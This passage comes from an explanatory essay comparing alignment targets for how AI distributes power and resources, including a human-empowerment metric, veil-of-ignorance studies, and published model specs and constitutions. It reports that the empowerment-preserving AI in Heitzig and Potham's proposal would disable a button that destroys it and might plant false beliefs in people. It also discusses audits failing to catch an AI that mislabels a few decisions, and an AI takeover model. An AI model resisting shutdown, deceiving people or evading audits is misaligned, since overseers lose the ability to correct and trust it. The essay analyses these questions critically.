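1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the AI mislabels only ten decisions a day, auditors need about 1,000 days on average to find one. Ten decisions a day could be enough to change who controls a society. This calculation also assumes that the auditors understand every decision they check.

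### Measuring and preserving human power

Developers could also measure how much power humans have and train an AI to preserve it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose such an objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, rather than trying to find out what she actually wants. A goal here is any condition of the world that she could want to bring about.

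For each of a person's goals, the AI estimates *C*, the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, discounted for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how other people and the AI are likely to behave. *C* cannot exceed 1, which prevents anyone from dominating the calculation as Nozick's utility monster does.

A person's power, measured in bits, is

*I* = log₂ (sum, over all her possible goals, of *C*²)

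The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice. Squaring *C* favours reliable options. A person who can choose any one of eight outcomes with certainty has three bits of power. Two certain options give one bit, while four options that each have a 50% chance of success give none, because 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

The AI then combines everyone's power:

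*P* = −log₂ (sum, over all people, of 1/2ᵉ), where *e* = *ξI*

The number *ξ* sets the aversion to inequality. With *ξ* = 1, *P* is 3 if two people have four bits each, but only about 1 if one has 20 bits and the other has one, even though the second pair has far more bits in total. Giving more power to someone who is already extremely powerful adds almost nothing to *P*.

This formula limits trade-offs between people. Suppose several people have one bit each, and the AI could take away one person's last bit to benefit the others. If there are at most 2^ξ − 1 others, no gain to them can make up for her loss. At *ξ* = 1, the rule protects her against one other person, and at *ξ* = 10 against 1,023. To protect her against everyone else in a population of ten billion, *ξ* would have to be about 33.2. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but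 they think minimal individual rights can justify it. The prioritarian formula gives weaker protection because it lets enough tiny benefits outweigh any loss.

Finally, the AI combines *P* across time and possible futures in a way that penalises both inequality between periods and uncertainty about outcomes. It favours actions that score well but doesn't fully maximise the score, because the measure may leave out something important.

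In the simple cases Heitzig and Potham work out, such an AI would avoid giving people too many options. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With 19 options she has about 2.4 bits of power, but with 100 she has only 1.5 because she makes more mistakes. The AI would also ask for confirmation before acting on some orders. If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay matters little to her, it would ask once.

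They also predict that the AI would make binding promises so that people could plan around its behaviour, and would usually divide resources equally. In most of the cases they consider, it would let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive her of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate.

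The formula leaves out the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham recognise that an AI could gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries only it can understand. They doubt this is necessarily bad if humans gain power too. In Bales's terms, their objective protects people's power *to* do things but does not prevent an AI from having power *over* them. On Pettit's account, an AI that disables the button that could destroy it would still be a master, even if it greatly expanded what people could do.

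The main formula also measures only the power of individuals. Hardly anyone could decide the fate of a galaxy alone, so the formula's value might fall only slightly if humanity as a whole lost that ability. Heitzig and Potham mention that developers could also measure the power of groups. Developers would need to do this for the objective to account for disenfranchisement.

The proposal is still theoretical. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for large environments and want independent researchers to look for flaws. To discourage people's dependence on the AI, they suggest making it assume there is a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even reducing human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

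### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Developers might also ask people which principle an AI should follow. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports early experiments on this. They adapted John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their place in it.

In five online studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, although most participants believed they were human. Some members had densely wooded fields and others had sparse ones. The participant chose whether the AI should help the members with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had, while others chose behind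 a veil of ignorance, without knowing their field.

| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds of helping the worst off, behind the veil compared with not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

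Participants then received a new field at random and chose again. In study 2, some participants had first chosen to help the worst off but would now gain by switching. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had not. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%.

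This is fairly good evidence that the veil makes people more willing to have an AI help the worst off. It doesn't show that they prefer prioritarianism to sufficientarianism, because participants couldn't choose a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a guaranteed minimum combined with maximisation, which had support in some earlier experiments. The stakes were also small, with a maximum harvest bonus of £1.50, and the AI was a tool with no interests of its own.

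Participants couldn't vote on who controlled the AI either. Rawls thought people behind the veil would also choose equal basic liberties. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a later theoretical paper, includes those liberties in its Rawlsian approach to AI. A closer test of the relational view would let people give up some of the harvest for a say in the AI's decisions.

The veil would also work differently if it hid whether someone was human. With ten billion humans and 10¹⁵ conscious AI systems, someone behind it would have about a one in 100,000 chance of being human. If she wanted the highest expected welfare, she would mostly consider the AI systems. If she wanted to protect the worst off, as Rawls expected, she would choose an AI that helped whichever group they belonged to.

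### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The instructions that AI companies publish for their current models are closest to the relational target, because they emphasise human oversight. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's specification on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to what Heitzig and Potham try to measure.

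The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a principle that the model should cooperate with humans who monitor, correct or stop it. Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI said humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. It also promised not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. It prohibited the models from adopting self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources as goals of their own. They were also not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly told them to. A model that followed this rule would not maintain a welfare floor or maximise a weighted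 sum on its own initiative.

One reason for this restraint, according to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, is that the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution but was speaking for himself, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that its highest priority is safety. Safety here means that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down.

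Doug Belshaw, on the blog Open Thinkering, reports that the constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. This protects people from a company that might use an obedient AI to take over, but it requires Claude to judge which uses of power are legitimate. The more freely an AI can act on that judgement, the less its overseers control it. Refusing to help with a seizure of power is safer in this respect than trying to stop one, because a mistaken refusal leaves humans free to act without the AI.

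Someone also has to decide when to change these instructions. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but notes that it does not address who is in charge of amending it. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* calls for more protections and outside scrutiny. Relational egalitarians would have a similar concern about OpenAI's chain of command, which gives some people much more control over the AI than others. The company sets the boundaries, developers give instructions within them, and users come after developers.

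### Four allocations under three views

A fourth arrangement, allocation D, adds a human veto to allocation C. The shares stay the same, but every generation of humans can veto how the AI systems use their share. D departs from the original scenario because humans keep some control over the whole endowment.

| Allocation | Sufficientarianism | Prioritarianism | Relational egalitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
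| A: all to humans | Humans can have enough; conscious AI systems may not | Best if AI systems have no welfare; potentially terrible if they do | No AI ranks above humans; conscious AI systems may rank below them |
| B: all to super-beneficiaries | Fails unless they support humans from their share | Bad for humans, but enough happy AI minds could outweigh this | Fails, because humans depend on AI for everything |
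| C: 0.01% to humans | Succeeds while the guarantee holds | Good if AI minds are numerous and flourishing; poor if they feel nothing | Fails if AI systems alone decide matters that affect humans |
| D: C with a human veto | Succeeds, and humans can help defend the guarantee | Depends on what humans veto | Succeeds for humans if the veto works; may subordinate conscious AI systems |

For a sufficientarian, the veto is useful only as protection. If the guarantee in C were already perfect, D would be no better.

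Prioritarians would want to know how well humans used the veto. Suppose the AI systems' share will support minds at level 100 if things go well, but there is a chance *q* that it will support the same number of minds at level −100. Humans with a veto always stop the suffering, but they also mistakenly prevent a tenth of the flourishing minds. If we count only total welfare, D is better than C when

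90 × (1 − *q*) > 100 × (1 − *q*) − 100*q*

which is true when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A prioritarian would accept the veto at an even lower risk, because the suffering minds are so much worse off. But if humans often blocked good projects out of fear or indifference, the veto could do more harm than good.

For relational egalitarians, D has a different problem if the AI systems are moral equals, because ten billion humans could overrule 10¹⁵ minds about how those minds use their own resources. A fairer version would limit the human veto to decisions that affect humans and give the AI systems a matching veto over human decisions that affect them. Neither side would be subordinate in those matters, but humans could no longer stop the AI systems from wasting a distant galaxy. Humans might still need a say about suffering there, just as one country may object to torture in another without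 claiming to govern it.

### Choosing when the right view is uncertain

Developers may have to choose a target before anyone knows which moral view is correct. They could give each view a probability and weight its verdict accordingly. Suppose that, compared with C, D is 60 points better by relational standards and 5 points worse by prioritarian ones, while sufficientarians are indifferent. D then has the higher expected score if

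60 × *p*(relational) > 5 × *p*(priority)

Someone would have to be more than 12 times as confident in prioritarianism to choose C.

However, this calculation assumes that a point means the same on both scales. With 10¹⁵ AI minds at level 100, a 5% loss of their welfare is more than 5,000 times the total welfare of ten billion humans at level 90, so a prioritarian might insist that each of her points count for 100 relational ones. Someone would then have to be more than eight times as confident in relational egalitarianism as in prioritarianism to choose D. Neither view provides a way to convert between the scales, so it may be better to look for targets that are only modestly worse by each view's own standards.

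**A reserved human share.** Developers could make an AI treat some resources as permanently off limits. This is easier to check than welfare, because people can see who controls a star even if they disagree about what makes a life good. The reserve would satisfy many sufficientarians, but relational egalitarians would still want limits on the AI's power outside it. The same resources could have supported 100 billion super-beneficiary AI minds, ten times the human population. An AI could follow the rule but defeat its purpose by reserving the dimmest galaxies or ones that humans could not reach in time. Letting humans choose their galaxies first would help prevent this.

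**Broad benefit.** In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should share in the benefits, partly because they were all exposed to the risks. They also want to satisfy a wide range of values that require only a minute fraction of resources and that few people oppose for any reason other than the resources used. This handles disagreement about satiable interests well, because satisfying one group takes little from another. People whose values require vast resources would get much less of what they want.

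Wide distribution also gives resources to people who would misuse them. If one person in a million wanted to create suffering minds, an equal division of the human share under allocation C would give these 8,000 people about 40 billion stars. Someone would need the power to stop them, and that power would need limits. Paying people an income instead of giving them resources would leave them dependent on the payer.

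**Delaying irreversible allocation.** Developers could have AI systems leave distant galaxies unclaimed, or use them only in reversible ways, while humans and AI systems learned more about ethics and consciousness. Greenblatt estimates that a thousand-year delay would lose fewer than 4,000 galaxies, about 1% of what humans would have under C. People would not have to wait for new medicines, because curing diseases on Earth does not require distant galaxies.

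The delay would also give people time to correct a bad target. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI needs to be corrigible, meaning in their model that it can revise its goals as new information arrives without corrupting them. In one of their purely illustrative cases, an AI that takes over has a 50% chance of starting with the wrong goals. If it starts with the right ones, it has a 50% chance of being unable to adapt them later. The total chance of failure is

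0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

Making the AI corrigible would reduce this risk to 50%. The rest remains because, in the model, humans can no longer correct an AI that has taken over with bad goals. A delay can therefore help most if developers use it to test and correct the target before giving an AI that much control.

The main difficulty with waiting is enforcing it. A group that secretly launched probes could claim galaxies before anyone else arrived, and if everyone's probes travelled at the same speed, nobody could catch up. Preventing this might require an AI to monitor every launch site in the solar system, which would give it much of the power that relational egalitarians want to limit. Humans would also need a way to end the delay. If one person could extend it indefinitely, the galaxies might stay empty forever. But if a majority could end it at any time, a temporary majority could make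 a permanent choice for everyone born later.
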